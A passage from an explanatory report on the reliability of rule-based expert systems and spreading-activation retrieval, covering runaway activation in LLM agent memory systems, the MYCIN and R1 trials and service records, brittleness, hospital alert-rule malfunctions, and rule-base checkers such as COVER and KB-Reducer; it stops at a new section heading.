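Two different questions start with different mixtures of activity patterns, and each step multiplies every pattern by its eigenvalue. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1.05, the next is 0.95, and both patterns start at the same size. After 50 steps, the first pattern is about 150 times as large as the second. Both questions therefore end with almost the same proportions of activity, even if their starting points had little in common. Rescaling all the activities afterwards doesn't make the results distinct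 again, because it leaves the proportions unchanged.

The same thing can happen even when total activity never grows. Suppose each node keeps part of its activity and divides the rest equally among its neighbours, with nothing lost and no further input. In a connected network with two-way links, each node's final activity is proportional to its number of links. A node with 12 links ends up with four times as much activity as a node with three, whether an operator asked about a leak or a power failure.

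Different queries produce different activation in the early steps, before the strongest pattern takes over. In *Node Similarities from Spreading Activation*, Thiel and Berthold use these steps by comparing nodes by their activation patterns over time. Most programs simply stop after a few steps or keep adding input from the query.

### Stopping early, decay and shared links

Recent memory systems for language-model agents illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of such controls. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, often over many conversations, and they need somewhere outside the model to store what happened. *SYNAPSE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores past conversations as a network of events and concepts and uses spreading activation to select memories for each question.

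Spreading activation improved SYNAPSE's answers in its developers' own tests. The tests used the model GPT-4o mini and LoCoMo, a set of questions about long invented conversations. F1 scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, with 100 as a perfect match. Excluding trick questions about things that never came up in the conversations, SYNAPSE averaged 40.5 with spreading activation and 30.5 without it.

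At each step, a SYNAPSE node keeps half its activity and passes on up to 0.8 times the original amount, so the linear part of the update could multiply activity by as much as 1.3. The system prevents unlimited growth by using an S-shaped function to keep each result between 0 and 1, and by stopping after three steps. Stopping after two steps lowered the score to 37.7, while continuing to four gave 40.1. A step limit prevents a long runaway, but it also keeps activity from reaching memories more than that many links away.

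*Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (Pattichis and Dovrolis, 2026) adapts the SYNAPSE update for a memory called Memini, in which links between concepts strengthen as the concepts keep appearing together. The adapted formula has no S-shaped function, so if the link weights are large enough, activation keeps growing until the fixed number of steps runs out. The paper presents Memini as an early design and includes no retrieval experiments.

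A designer can also increase decay. In the network with five links per node, raising g from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the growth factor from 1.05 to 0.95, but it also makes activation fade faster with distance. Along a one-way chain, each node settles at a/g times the activity of the node before it, which is a quarter when g is 0.2 and a sixth when g is 0.3. A cause three links from a symptom would therefore receive 1/64 of the symptom's activity when g is 0.2 and 1/216 when g is 0.3. More decay might hide the explanation the operator needs.

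In SYNAPSE, decay also helps separate current facts from old ones. When Jiang and colleagues removed it, the score on questions about time fell from 50.1 to 14.2. Raising the decay rate from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the average score from 40.5 to 38.1.

Shrager and colleagues divided each node's output among its links, which prevents a node from sending out more activation simply because it has more links. When Jiang and colleagues removed this division, the score on open-domain questions fell from 25.9 to 16.8. Common concepts accumulated too much activation and flooded the network with generic associations. Among recent results, this is the closest to a measurement of runaway activation.

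The drawback is that a well-connected node is sometimes the right explanation. If a failed power supply feeds 40 instruments, each instrument gets only a fortieth of the activation the supply node passes on. SYNAPSE also limits each node to its 15 strongest incoming links, which keeps the network sparse but may remove a weak link that matters in a rare case.

### Thresholds and competition

A threshold stops weak activity from spreading or influencing the answer, but it doesn't slow growth among nodes already above it. Like MYCIN's cut-off, it also makes borderline results sensitive to tiny changes.

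SYNAPSE refuses to answer a question if the activation of its most active memory is below a threshold of 0.12. With no threshold, it scored 60.2 on trick questions. At 0.12 it scored 96.6, but it wrongly refused 2.1% of ordinary questions. Raising the threshold to 0.20 improved the trick-question score only slightly, to 98.1, and increased wrongful refusals to 8.5%. In a plant, a program with such a threshold might offer no diagnosis for a real fault with faint symptoms.

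SYNAPSE also makes nodes compete, so that highly active nodes reduce the activity of weaker ones. Without competition, the score on open-domain questions fell from 25.9 to 22.4. But competition can suppress the right answer. In one stored conversation, John put on his green jacket and left for the airport. When somebody asked what colour the jacket was, the well-connected "airport trip" node reached 0.85 and suppressed the jacket memory to 0.11, just under the threshold. Jiang and colleagues call this "cognitive tunneling". A similar system in the coolant plant might suppress a single report of a stuck gauge if many better-connected nodes pointed to a leak.

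Another way to keep activity relevant is to compare nodes with the question at every step. *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a method that reduces activity more at nodes that match the question less closely, and stops after a fixed number of steps. This should limit drift into unrelated subjects, but it may also weaken a necessary intermediate fact that doesn't resemble the question.

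### Fixed totals and restarts

Normalisation rescales all activities after each step so that their total stays the same. This prevents numerical growth completely, but the total no longer reflects how strong the evidence was. A vague question and a precise one both end with a total of 1, so the program can't use the total to detect when it has no relevant information. Even with normalisation, the ranking stops depending on the question if the program runs for many steps without new input.

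OpenCog, an open-source AI project, uses a budget for a similar purpose. Its attention-allocation system gives each item in memory an amount of short-term importance, which works like money. The system deducts importance from items while they stay in the focus of attention and adds it to those that prove useful. The additions come from a limited fund, so one group of items can gain importance only if others lose it or the fund shrinks. This controls the total but makes unrelated problems compete for importance. If a leak and an electrical fault occur together, attention to one can reduce attention to the other, even if an operator needs to know about both.

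Restarts keep the total fixed while continually adding activity at the nodes that match the query. The best-known method is personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. *TAGGRAPH* (2026), which uses it to search an agent's past conversations, gives the update as

x(new) = α × (activity arriving along links) + (1 − α) × s

Here s is the starting pattern for the query, and the entries of x and s each sum to 1. With α = 0.85, a common choice, 85% of the activity moves along links at each step and the other 15% returns to the starting nodes. The difference between any two initial states shrinks by at least 15% per step, so less than 4% of it remains after 20 steps. The activity therefore settles regardless of how many links the network has, and the result still depends on the query because s enters at every step.

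Restarting more often keeps activity closer to the query but makes distant facts harder to reach. Activity travels an average of nearly six links before returning when α = 0.85, but only one when α = 0.5.

Restarts also don't prevent hubs from attracting too much activity. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) reports that in HippoRAG 2, a retrieval system that uses personalised PageRank, activity tends to gather at generic nodes such as "United States" or "Song". Its proposed remedy, adjusting the links for each question, reduced reliance on heavily connected nodes in a sample of 100 questions.

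The calculation can be guaranteed to settle and still give a poor answer. In *EngramRAG*, Potineni, Giri and colleagues (2026) tested personalised PageRank alone on LoCoMo. It retrieved only 8.5% of the relevant material in its top five results, compared with 48.7% for an ordinary keyword search. Their own system, which combines a modified PageRank with keyword and similarity searches, retrieved 53.2%. They built the PageRank baseline themselves, so a more carefully tuned version might do better.

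### Runaway through repeated use

Even if activity settles within each search, it can run away over many searches when the program strengthens whatever it retrieves. Each retrieval makes a memory easier to retrieve, so it is retrieved more often. EngramRAG has this feedback loop because it directs 40% of its restart activity to memories that users have retrieved often or recently, and it strengthens links between memories retrieved together.

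Potineni and colleagues designed the restarts to limit this effect. They use the logarithm of the number of retrievals, so a memory retrieved 1,000 times gets only about ten times the weight of one retrieved once, if both were last used at the same time. They also reduce the weight of memories not used recently. But the formula for strengthening links has no logarithm. Each joint retrieval adds a full contribution that fades with time, so a pair of memories often retrieved together can still gain a large advantage.

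Lai (2026), in *CAMeR*, observed a related form of saturation in a memory system with no links. CAMeR multiplies each memory's weight by 0.99 in every round and adds 0.2 if the question activates that memory, up to a maximum of 1. On a set of conversation summaries that all described the same person, every question activated every memory, and all the weights rose to about 0.99. One activation offsets the decay from roughly 20 rounds without use, so even with more varied questions, a memory used once in 20 rounds could stay nearly as strong as one used every time.

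Too much decay caused the opposite problem. Lai recreated two other systems whose memories fade with time and ran them for 100 rounds. Their average weights fell to 0.115 and 0.036, and memories that questions had activated ended up weaker on average than memories that no question had activated. A designer who increases decay to fix saturation may get this result instead.

None of these works reports an accident caused by runaway activation. The evidence consists of mathematics, simulations and lower scores on question-answering tests. The recent systems retrieve memories or documents, so when they fail, they usually give a wrong answer or miss a fact. Their caps and step limits also prevent the unlimited growth that Shrager and colleagues simulated. The lack of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence that the method would be safe in a plant or a cockpit, where a program might have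 to run continuously while people added new links.

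## How have these systems performed in trials and in service?

MYCIN and R1 are better documented than most expert systems. MYCIN did well in a rigorous trial but never entered service. R1, which configured VAX computers, passed a much less rigorous trial and was then used daily for years, during which its users questioned a large share of its work.

### MYCIN against the doctors

MYCIN's developers tested its advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN, describes the first two trials, which covered blood infections. In the first, five Stanford doctors reviewed 15 cases and gave the program an approval rating of just under 75%. In the second, five judges from Stanford and five from elsewhere gave it about the same rating.

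The developers had wanted the program to score 90% before they released it for clinical use. But the judges knew they were assessing a computer, and some seem to have held it to a stricter standard than they would have applied to a colleague. Also, nobody knew what score a good doctor would have received.

The third trial dealt with both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN with doctors at choosing drugs for ten cases of meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause. A doctor who didn't know the program's methods or its meningitis rules picked the patients from a county hospital's records. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis.

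MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received formed a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They first wrote down what they would have prescribed, then marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program.

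| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

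MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later found 37 inconsistencies among the judges' 800 ratings. Some judges had rejected a treatment identical to their own, and some had rated identical prescriptions differently. That averages nearly four inconsistent ratings per prescriber, which is more than MYCIN's lead. The trial is good evidence that the program chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists and much better than a student, but not that it was better than the specialists.

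Letsinger also found that two randomly chosen judges would agree only 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable, which suggests that the original target of 90% was unrealistic. He then scored each judge by the other judges' ratings, using the cases where the judge's own choice matched a prescription they had rated. The judges averaged 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN.

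MYCIN had an advantage with rare diseases. Prescribers missed a treatable infection seven times in all, and five of those misses came in a single case of tuberculous meningitis, which MYCIN identified. One subtle clue was that the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. A doctor may not think of tuberculosis, but a program checks for every disease in its knowledge base each time.

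MYCIN also prescribed sparingly. Like MYCIN, the county hospital's doctors missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. In the three cases where MYCIN's treatment did not get approval from a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the judges wanted a two-drug combination.

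### What the trial left open

Ten cases are too few to support a claim of reliability. A program that missed a treatable infection in 26% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of missing none in ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the small number of cases was their main limitation. They said that trying the program on several hundred other cases had confirmed its competence, but they gave no figures.

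The trial also started from tidy patient summaries, whereas in a hospital somebody would have had to examine the patient, decide what mattered and type it in. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, a consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and few doctors wanted to type that many answers. They also couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked about it.

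MYCIN's developers intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infectious disease in 1978. Their medical collaborators were moving on, hospitals didn't have the computers it needed, and the agencies that funded the work wouldn't support both the medicine and the AI research. So there is no ward data on how doctors would have used MYCIN's advice or whether patients would have fared better.

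In the chapter, the group admits it was naive to expect a program to be adopted because it performed well and met a need. Its later program, ONCOCIN, fitted more easily into a clinic's routine. Doctors entered data in a form that resembled their usual flow sheet. In one version, they stated their own plan first, and the program objected only if it judged that plan significantly worse than its own.

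### R1's fifty orders

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check every order for missing parts and work out where each component would go. *The Formative Years* is McDermott's account of building R1 to do this and of what happened when Digital began to use it.

Rushby reports that the original plan for accepting R1 was to have it configure 50 orders for a panel of 12 experts, and to repeat this every three weeks with 50 new orders until the results were good enough. In practice, Digital ran five rounds of ten orders, using whichever orders were most recent. McDermott says the panel had six experts, who spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others.

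R1 made 12 mistakes in the 50 orders, ten of them in details finer than those human configurers usually worked out. After each round, McDermott and a Digital engineer fixed the problems and reran the faulty orders. The panel of experts was extremely impressed and recommended that Digital start using the program. People expected that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

A year later, Rushby reports, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and was changing 40% to 50% of them. McDermott's account is somewhat milder. Between May and December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, and the causes were spread fairly evenly over five groups:

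- a wrong description of a component in the database;
- a wrong rule;
- a missing rule;
- a mistake in the data that somebody had entered;
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report.

If each report concerned one problem, R1's rules were at fault in about 16% of orders, and its rules or its component data in about 24%, the same rate as the 12 mistakes in 50 orders during the trial. The trial error rate was therefore a fair indication of later performance, and people were too quick to assume that correcting those 12 mistakes would nearly complete the system.

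### Why fixing the mistakes changed so little

An example with invented numbers shows why the assumption was wrong. Suppose R1 lacked rules for 200 unusual combinations of components, each of which appeared in one order out of 1,000. About 18% of orders would then contain at least one of these combinations. Fifty orders would reveal about ten of the 200, and adding rules for those ten would reduce the share of orders that failed only from 18% to 17%.

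Rushby blames the choice of test cases. Many of the orders were trivial, and nobody had looked for hard ones that might defeat the program. Recent orders are a reasonable sample for estimating how often a program will fail on similar work, but an inefficient way to find its gaps, since most repeat what it already handles. They also stop being representative when the work changes. By June 1980 the average order contained significantly more components than during the trial.

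The experts also disagreed about what a correct configuration was. A reviewer who changed R1's layout might have been correcting an error or substituting a preference, so the 40% to 50% figure is not quite an error rate. The panel's approval might also have reflected preference rather than correctness. It was also unclear whether the technicians who assembled the computers followed R1's detailed layouts.

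One serious problem arose even though R1 did what its designers had specified. About 20% of orders lacked a part that the computer needed, and R1 added it. The plants instead assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams were useless to them for those orders. McDermott learned of this only when a plant manager mentioned it in July 1980. The panel had checked whether the configurations were right but had not checked whether a plant could build from them.

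McDermott and two Digital employees solved this with less than a month of work by having R1 configure incomplete orders a second time without the parts that depended on something missing. The program became dependable over the following years. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that it had grown to 2,500 rules and configured the orders for every VAX-11 computer made in the United States. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of undated lecture notes, gives its accuracy as 95% to 98% after 80,000 orders and its savings as $25 million a year, but adds that the program later needed expensive rewriting.

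R1's success is evidence against the claim that hand-written rules never work in practice. But R1 became reliable by making mistakes on real orders while people checked its output, which McDermott describes as continuous testing. Digital could accept those mistakes because a bad configuration meant delay and rework. Finding a program's missing rules this way in a cockpit or an intensive care unit would endanger passengers and patients.

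### Brittleness

R1's mistakes were fairly easy to notice because a technician can see that a cable is too short. A missing rule is more dangerous when the output looks normal. Brittleness, or abrupt failure on cases the developers didn't foresee, follows from the way an inference engine works.

A fact that no rule mentions has no effect on the engine. In an unforeseen case, there may be no matching rule, so the program does nothing and the user may assume that nothing is wrong, as with the astronaut's backpack. Or the rules for a familiar case may match, and the program gives the answer for that case. The engine can't check whether the new case resembles the ones the rule writers had in mind, because the rule base doesn't record them.

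If a technician drains part of the cooling circuit for maintenance and leaves the pump running, the pressure is low while the pump is on, so the program reports a suspected leak under rule 1. An operator who knew about the maintenance would see that the rule didn't apply. The program has no fact for maintenance, so it reports the leak with the same certainty factor as it would for a burst pipe.

MYCIN could choose only from a list of 120 organisms, and its rules linked just 25 of them directly to evidence. If a patient was infected with an unlisted organism, the program could still propose the most plausible listed ones. It also failed to detect some impossible cases. McCarthy once tried to trick it by entering amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, as the source of a male patient's culture, and MYCIN accepted this. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that users without medical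 training, including one of its authors, found similar gaps by accident.

Despite this weakness, MYCIN handled missing information well. In one of the trial cases, a purple rash was an important sign of meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues say that if the doctor had overlooked the rash, the program would still have recommended treatment for that disease based on the patient's age and spinal fluid. MYCIN's developers had expected findings to be missing and had written rules to allow for it, but they hadn't expected input describing a pregnant man.

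Developers can add checks that reject impossible values or refuse patients outside the program's field. These checks take little effort to add and are worth having, but each one covers only a kind of unusual case that somebody has anticipated. Doctors also get some unforeseen cases wrong, but a doctor may realise that something doesn't fit and call a colleague. The MYCIN trial couldn't measure this difference between doctors and the program, because all ten patients had the disease that the rules covered.

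### An analogy from an airliner's brakes

A landing accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 illustrates the same mechanism, but only by analogy, because the aircraft, a Lufthansa Airbus A320, used fixed conventional logic and not an expert system. Harper describes the accident in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, partly from memory of news reports, so his details may be inaccurate.

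When an airliner lands, wing panels called ground spoilers rise and the wheel brakes engage to slow it down. In Harper's account, the aircraft's systems prevented both from operating too early by holding them back until sensors showed that its weight had settled on the wheels. At Warsaw, the pilots had wrong information about the wind and landed fast, with the wings banked. The wings were still producing lift and the weight didn't settle evenly, so the spoilers and brakes stayed off for a considerable part of the runway, and the aircraft ran off the end.

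Harper thinks the logic was sound. Braking on unevenly loaded wheels can swing an aircraft off the side of the runway, which at high speed is just as bad, so he argues that waiting was correct and that it failed because of the surroundings. His defence is fair, since the condition guarded against a real danger. But the designers used weight on the wheels as a sign that the aircraft had landed, and this aircraft was on the runway without that sign. The logic could not represent that situation, much as the coolant rules cannot represent maintenance.

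### When the world changes and the rules don't

A rule that is correct when written can be wrong a few years later. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's success partly to its up-to-date knowledge. In one of the ten cases, MYCIN recommended combining two antifungal drugs in a way that only recent issues of specialist journals described. Work on the rules stopped in 1978, so that advantage would have disappeared within a few years.

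Maintenance drift can make a program's advice outdated even when nobody changes the program. By 1977, for instance, doctors had reported kidney inflammation in patients who took the antibiotic methicillin, and they generally preferred a related drug, nafcillin, for staphylococcal infections. A rule that recommended methicillin would have kept firing and passing every old test, because the expected answers in those tests came from the same period as the rule.

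Digital relied on staff to keep R1 up to date. The group that took over the system was to have 12 members in its first year, including three who only collected data on components. The company had no single source for this information, and compiling the first full database of 420 components had taken about three months. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain R1 themselves, because none of them knew the language it was written in.

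Hospitals now face the same problem with the rules in their electronic records, which warn doctors about drug interactions or remind them of overdue tests. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions of such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who took amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. When the drug's internal code changed in another system, the rule still checked for the old one, and nobody noticed for about three years.

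The other three failures had different causes. In one, someone accidentally edited a rule for screening children for lead poisoning, and the reminders stopped. In another, an upgrade of the record software caused a burst of false alerts. In the third, a fault in an outside drug-classification system led a rule to suggest drugs such as aspirin to doctors whose patients were already taking one. Of the four failures, only the lead-screening one came from a change to the rule itself. A reviewer who read the other three rules would have found nothing wrong.

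Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical computing. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two thirds had them at least once a year. The survey was small, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so 93% is not a reliable estimate for all hospitals. The replies still suggest that malfunctions like those in Boston also happen elsewhere.

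In 2018 the group classified 68 malfunctions from 14 sites and found that user complaints were the most common way of discovering them. Doctors are more likely to report a pointless alert, which annoys them, than a missing one, because they usually have no idea that it should have appeared. Missing alerts were still common in the collection, and their true share is probably higher.

### How reliable were they?

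Nobody can calculate the reliability of these systems from this record, because an estimate needs both a count of failures and a count of the hours or cases in which the program could have failed. Wright and colleagues counted malfunctions, but not the rules that were working correctly or the occasions on which each rule should have fired. Both numbers are roughly known for R1, but its experts disagreed about what counted as a failure. MYCIN was tested on ten cases in a blinded trial and never entered service.

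Most other expert systems of the period left less evidence of how well they performed. In 1984 *The Problem of Evaluation* named only two main examples of programs whose decisions had undergone structured evaluation, MYCIN and the mineral exploration adviser PROSPECTOR. It added that essentially no expert system had been formally assessed for acceptance by its intended users.

The lack of data matters more when a failure would be more serious. If failures occur at a constant rate and a program runs for t hours without one, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/t per hour. A program would need to run for 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years continuously, to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the FAA's limit for a major failure condition. The limit for a catastrophic condition, 10⁻⁹, would require 3 billion hours.

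Hours in service, like test results, are evidence only about the version of the program that produced them, and R1's developers added about 350 rules in the second half of 1980 alone. Leaving the rules unchanged to preserve the service record leads to maintenance drift.

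## What can checking and proof establish about a rule base?

Trials and service records cover only the cases that happen to come up. A checking program can examine the rules without running them, and a proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test.

Checkers look for anomalies, which are patterns in a rule base that may signal an error. Here are the main ones, each with a pair of rules for a cooling plant:

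| Anomaly | Meaning | Two-rule example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to what the others conclude | If the pressure is low, suspect a leak. If the pressure is low, suspect a leak and sound the alarm. |
| Subsumption | A general rule already covers every case of a more specific one | If the pressure is low, suspect a leak. If the pressure is low and the pump is on, suspect a leak. |
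| Contradiction | The same facts lead to incompatible conclusions | If the temperature is high, open the valve. If the temperature is high, close the valve. |
| Circularity | A conclusion depends on itself | If there is a leak, the circuit is losing water. If the circuit is losing water, there is a leak. |
| Missing case | No rule applies to a possible input | If the temperature is high, open the valve. If the temperature is normal, close the valve. (Neither covers a low temperature.) |
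| Unreachable rule | Nothing can satisfy a rule's conditions | If the pressure is low, suspect a leak. If there is a confirmed leak, shut down the plant. (Nothing ever confirms a leak.) |

An anomaly may be harmless. In the subsumption example, the specific rule just repeats part of the general one. But perhaps the plant's expert thinks low pressure matters only while the pump is running, and the author forgot to include that condition in the general rule. The program would then report a suspected leak whenever somebody switched the pump off. A checker cannot determine which explanation is right, so it reports the pair for a person to decide.

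### Checking with a table

According to Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the first checker was probably the one a Stanford group developed in 1982 for ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser. As Rushby describes it, the checker grouped the rules that set the same item. For each group, it made a table of every combination of values in the rules' conditions and filled in what the rules concluded. A row with incompatible conclusions signalled a contradiction, and an empty row signalled a missing rule.

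Rules 2 and 3 of the coolant system would form one group, because both set the valve. Rule 2 closes an open valve if a leak is suspected, and rule 3 opens a closed valve if the temperature is high. Their conditions depend on whether a leak is suspected, whether the temperature is high, and whether the valve is open. Each of these three facts is either true or false, so the table has eight rows.

Each rule applies in two rows, and the two never apply in the same row, so the table shows no contradiction. The other four rows are empty, so the checker would report four missing rules. All four reports would be false alarms, because in those cases the valve should stay where it is. The method also misses the real fault, which is that the two rules can open and close the valve forever.

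Lockheed's CHECK, developed in the mid-1980s, also looked for rules that form a cycle, so it should catch that fault. It reported illegal values, conditions that neither a rule nor the user could satisfy, and unused conclusions. Such checks can expose misspelled facts, such as the one in the program for the astronaut's backpack.

### Contradictions that no pair of rules shows

CHECK looked for contradictions between two rules at a time. Rushby gives a set of rules that is contradictory although no pair in it is. A version for the cooling plant has four rules:

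1. If the pressure is low or the flow has dropped, suspect a leak.
2. If the flow has dropped or the pump is noisy, suspect the pump.
3. If there is a suspected leak, close the valve.
4. If the pump is suspect, keep the valve open.

When the flow drops, rules 1 and 2 both fire, and rules 3 and 4 then produce opposite commands. Comparing only rules 3 and 4 does not reveal this contradiction, because their conditions differ and nothing in either rule shows that both conditions can hold at once.

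KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Labs in 1987, finds contradictions in a rule base by working out which inputs lead to each conclusion. It starts with the rules that use only inputs, then moves to rules that build on their conclusions, labelling each conclusion with the smallest sets of inputs that produce it. Suppose "close the valve" follows from low pressure or from a drop in flow, and "keep the valve open" follows from a drop in flow or from a noisy pump. A drop in flow appears in both labels, so the tool reports a contradiction. It also reports a potential contradiction if low pressure and a noisy pump occur together, which the rule writer can rule out by declaring that they never do.

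Combining the conditions of many rules can also reveal gaps. Rushby works through an example by Bellman and Walter in which several rules decide whether a variable is high, medium or false. When a certain fact doesn't hold, one rule covers numbers above 20, another covers numbers above 6 and up to 20, and a third covers numbers below 6. None covers exactly 6, which a reader could easily miss. Rushby gave the conditions to a theorem prover, which failed to prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover succeeded in a couple of seconds.

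### Why thorough checks are expensive

Comparing every pair of n rules takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 125,000 for 500 rules, which is easy for a computer. Following every chain of rules can be much harder. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, put the number of paths at b^d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, there are 9 paths for chains of two rules and 59,049 for chains of ten.

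KB-Reducer's labels can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Each input can be true, false, or absent in a set, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs.

Ginsberg argued that this worst case would rarely occur, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished all those combinations. Preece reports that KB-Reducer took ten hours of computing time on a system with 570 rules, for which it generated 35,000 sets of inputs. That is slow but tolerable, since the program can run unattended.

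### What COVER found in working systems

COVER, a checker from Concordia University and Bell Canada, runs its fastest checks first. It confirms that every condition and conclusion connects to something, then compares pairs of rules, and finally follows chains of rules. Preece and Shinghal ran it on five systems that developers had finished testing and delivered to users. Following the chains took seconds or minutes for four of the systems and hours for the fifth, a fault-diagnosis program at Bell Canada. The check was feasible because the chains were short in practice.

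Preece later published these counts for four of the five systems:

| System | Size (rules or similar items) | Redundancy | Contradiction | Circularity | Missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-finder for the astronaut's backpack | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES, which recommends adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN, which plans health care | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1, Bell Canada's fault-finder | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

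Preece says COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every system. His table doesn't separate errors from harmless anomalies, and it may leave out some harmless ones. It lists no missing cases for DMS1, but Preece and Shinghal quote one that COVER reported there. DMS1 had no rule for when a technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown. A technician who finds that a fuse is sound has no reason to replace it, so the program didn't need that rule.

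Preece and Shinghal found that anomalies often corresponded to real errors. The main exceptions were specific rules that deliberately overlapped with general ones, intentional loops, and missing cases in which the program was supposed to do nothing. The checks that took the least effort to run, which looked for conditions and conclusions that connect to nothing, seemed the most useful because the anomalies they found were very likely to be errors.

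One of the real errors was in DISPLAN, which the British health service used. One rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another marked a whole list of questions about the home as irrelevant for such a patient, and the list included "going home". The program could therefore answer both "no" and "irrelevant" to a question that allowed only one answer. An expert reading either rule would probably accept it, because the contradiction depends on a list stored elsewhere.

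In the backpack program, COVER found one of the miscopied roll rules, which required attitude hold to be off while the gyro was on. The rule was otherwise well formed, so COVER caught the error only because someone had declared that these two conditions never occur together.

Rushby and Crow found that the backpack program looped forever when the pilot gave no command, tested nothing when the pilot gave two at once, and worked only because of the order of rules in the file. These were the most serious faults in the program, but COVER apparently reported none of them, since Preece's later table lists no contradictions, loops or missing cases for it.

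Experiments with planted faults give a better estimate of how many faults checkers miss, because the experimenters know how many there are. Preece summarises two such experiments in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. In one, on two systems for nuclear power, people using an enhanced version of COVER found 59% of the planted faults. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups that only read the rules, took 18% less time and made half as many false reports.

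The third experiment used three altered versions of a 207-rule program for diagnosing aerospace faults. Three tools together found at least 61% of the faults in each version's rules, but fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. Checkers are clearly worth using, preferably several at once. But if real faults resemble the planted ones, a developer who uses the more capable tools and fixes everything they report may still leave about two in five faults in the rules.

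Rushby worried that if tools as crude as these checkers found problems in typical rule bases, many deeper problems might remain. He cites an experiment by Pearce with two programs for diagnosing a satellite's power system. One had 110 hand-written rules. A checker found seven problems in them, and the program correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The other had 75 rules, which a computer had generated from a model of the power system. It triggered no warnings from the checker, diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop.

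Fourteen failures in one project are limited evidence, but Rushby's preference for models makes sense where a good model exists. A reviewer can then examine the model, which is easier to understand than the rules, and treat the rules as compiler output.

### Rules as logic and rules as procedures

Checkers such as COVER treat a rule base as a set of logical statements, so the order of the rules does not affect what follows from them. But an inference engine fires the rules one at a time, and which rule it fires next can change the result.

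Two rules in DMS1 specify which circuit cards a technician should replace when certain warning lamps are on. The specific rule requires four lamps to be on. The general rule requires only three of those four and lists fewer cards to replace. Both rules apply when all four lamps are on, so COVER reported that the general rule subsumed the specific one.

In practice the program gave the right advice, because its engine tried rules in file order and the specific rule came first. The developers could have made the program independent of that order by making the general rule also require that the fourth lamp be off. They decided against it because it would have made the rules more complicated. The anomaly revealed a hidden dependence on rule order, like the one in the backpack program, rather than an error.

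Rules can also be logically consistent but conflict when an engine runs them. Adapted to the cooling plant, an example Rushby takes from Ginsberg might read "if the pressure is low, close the valve" and "if the pressure is low and the temperature is high, do not close the valve". These statements are logically consistent because both are true whenever the pressure isn't low. But if the pressure is low and the temperature is high, an engine that fires both rules will produce opposite orders.

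Rushby complained that none of the checkers he reviewed had formal definitions of consistency and completeness. Preece and Shinghal disagreed with him that the theory was poorly understood, and gave formal definitions of each anomaly. For instance, a rule R is redundant in a rule base K if, for every permissible set of inputs E, removing R leaves the conclusions unchanged:

{H : K infers H from E} = {H : K without R infers H from E}

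Preece and Shinghal's logical definitions of anomalies answer Rushby's complaint about missing definitions, but only for rules without certainty factors and only when people treat the rules as logic. They also assume the engine has certain properties, which their method doesn't check. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* also defines the anomalies in logic, and describes its account of what rules mean as approximate. Preece says few realistic systems are purely logical, which is the main reason some anomalies turn out not to be faults.

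### A proof about grocery bags

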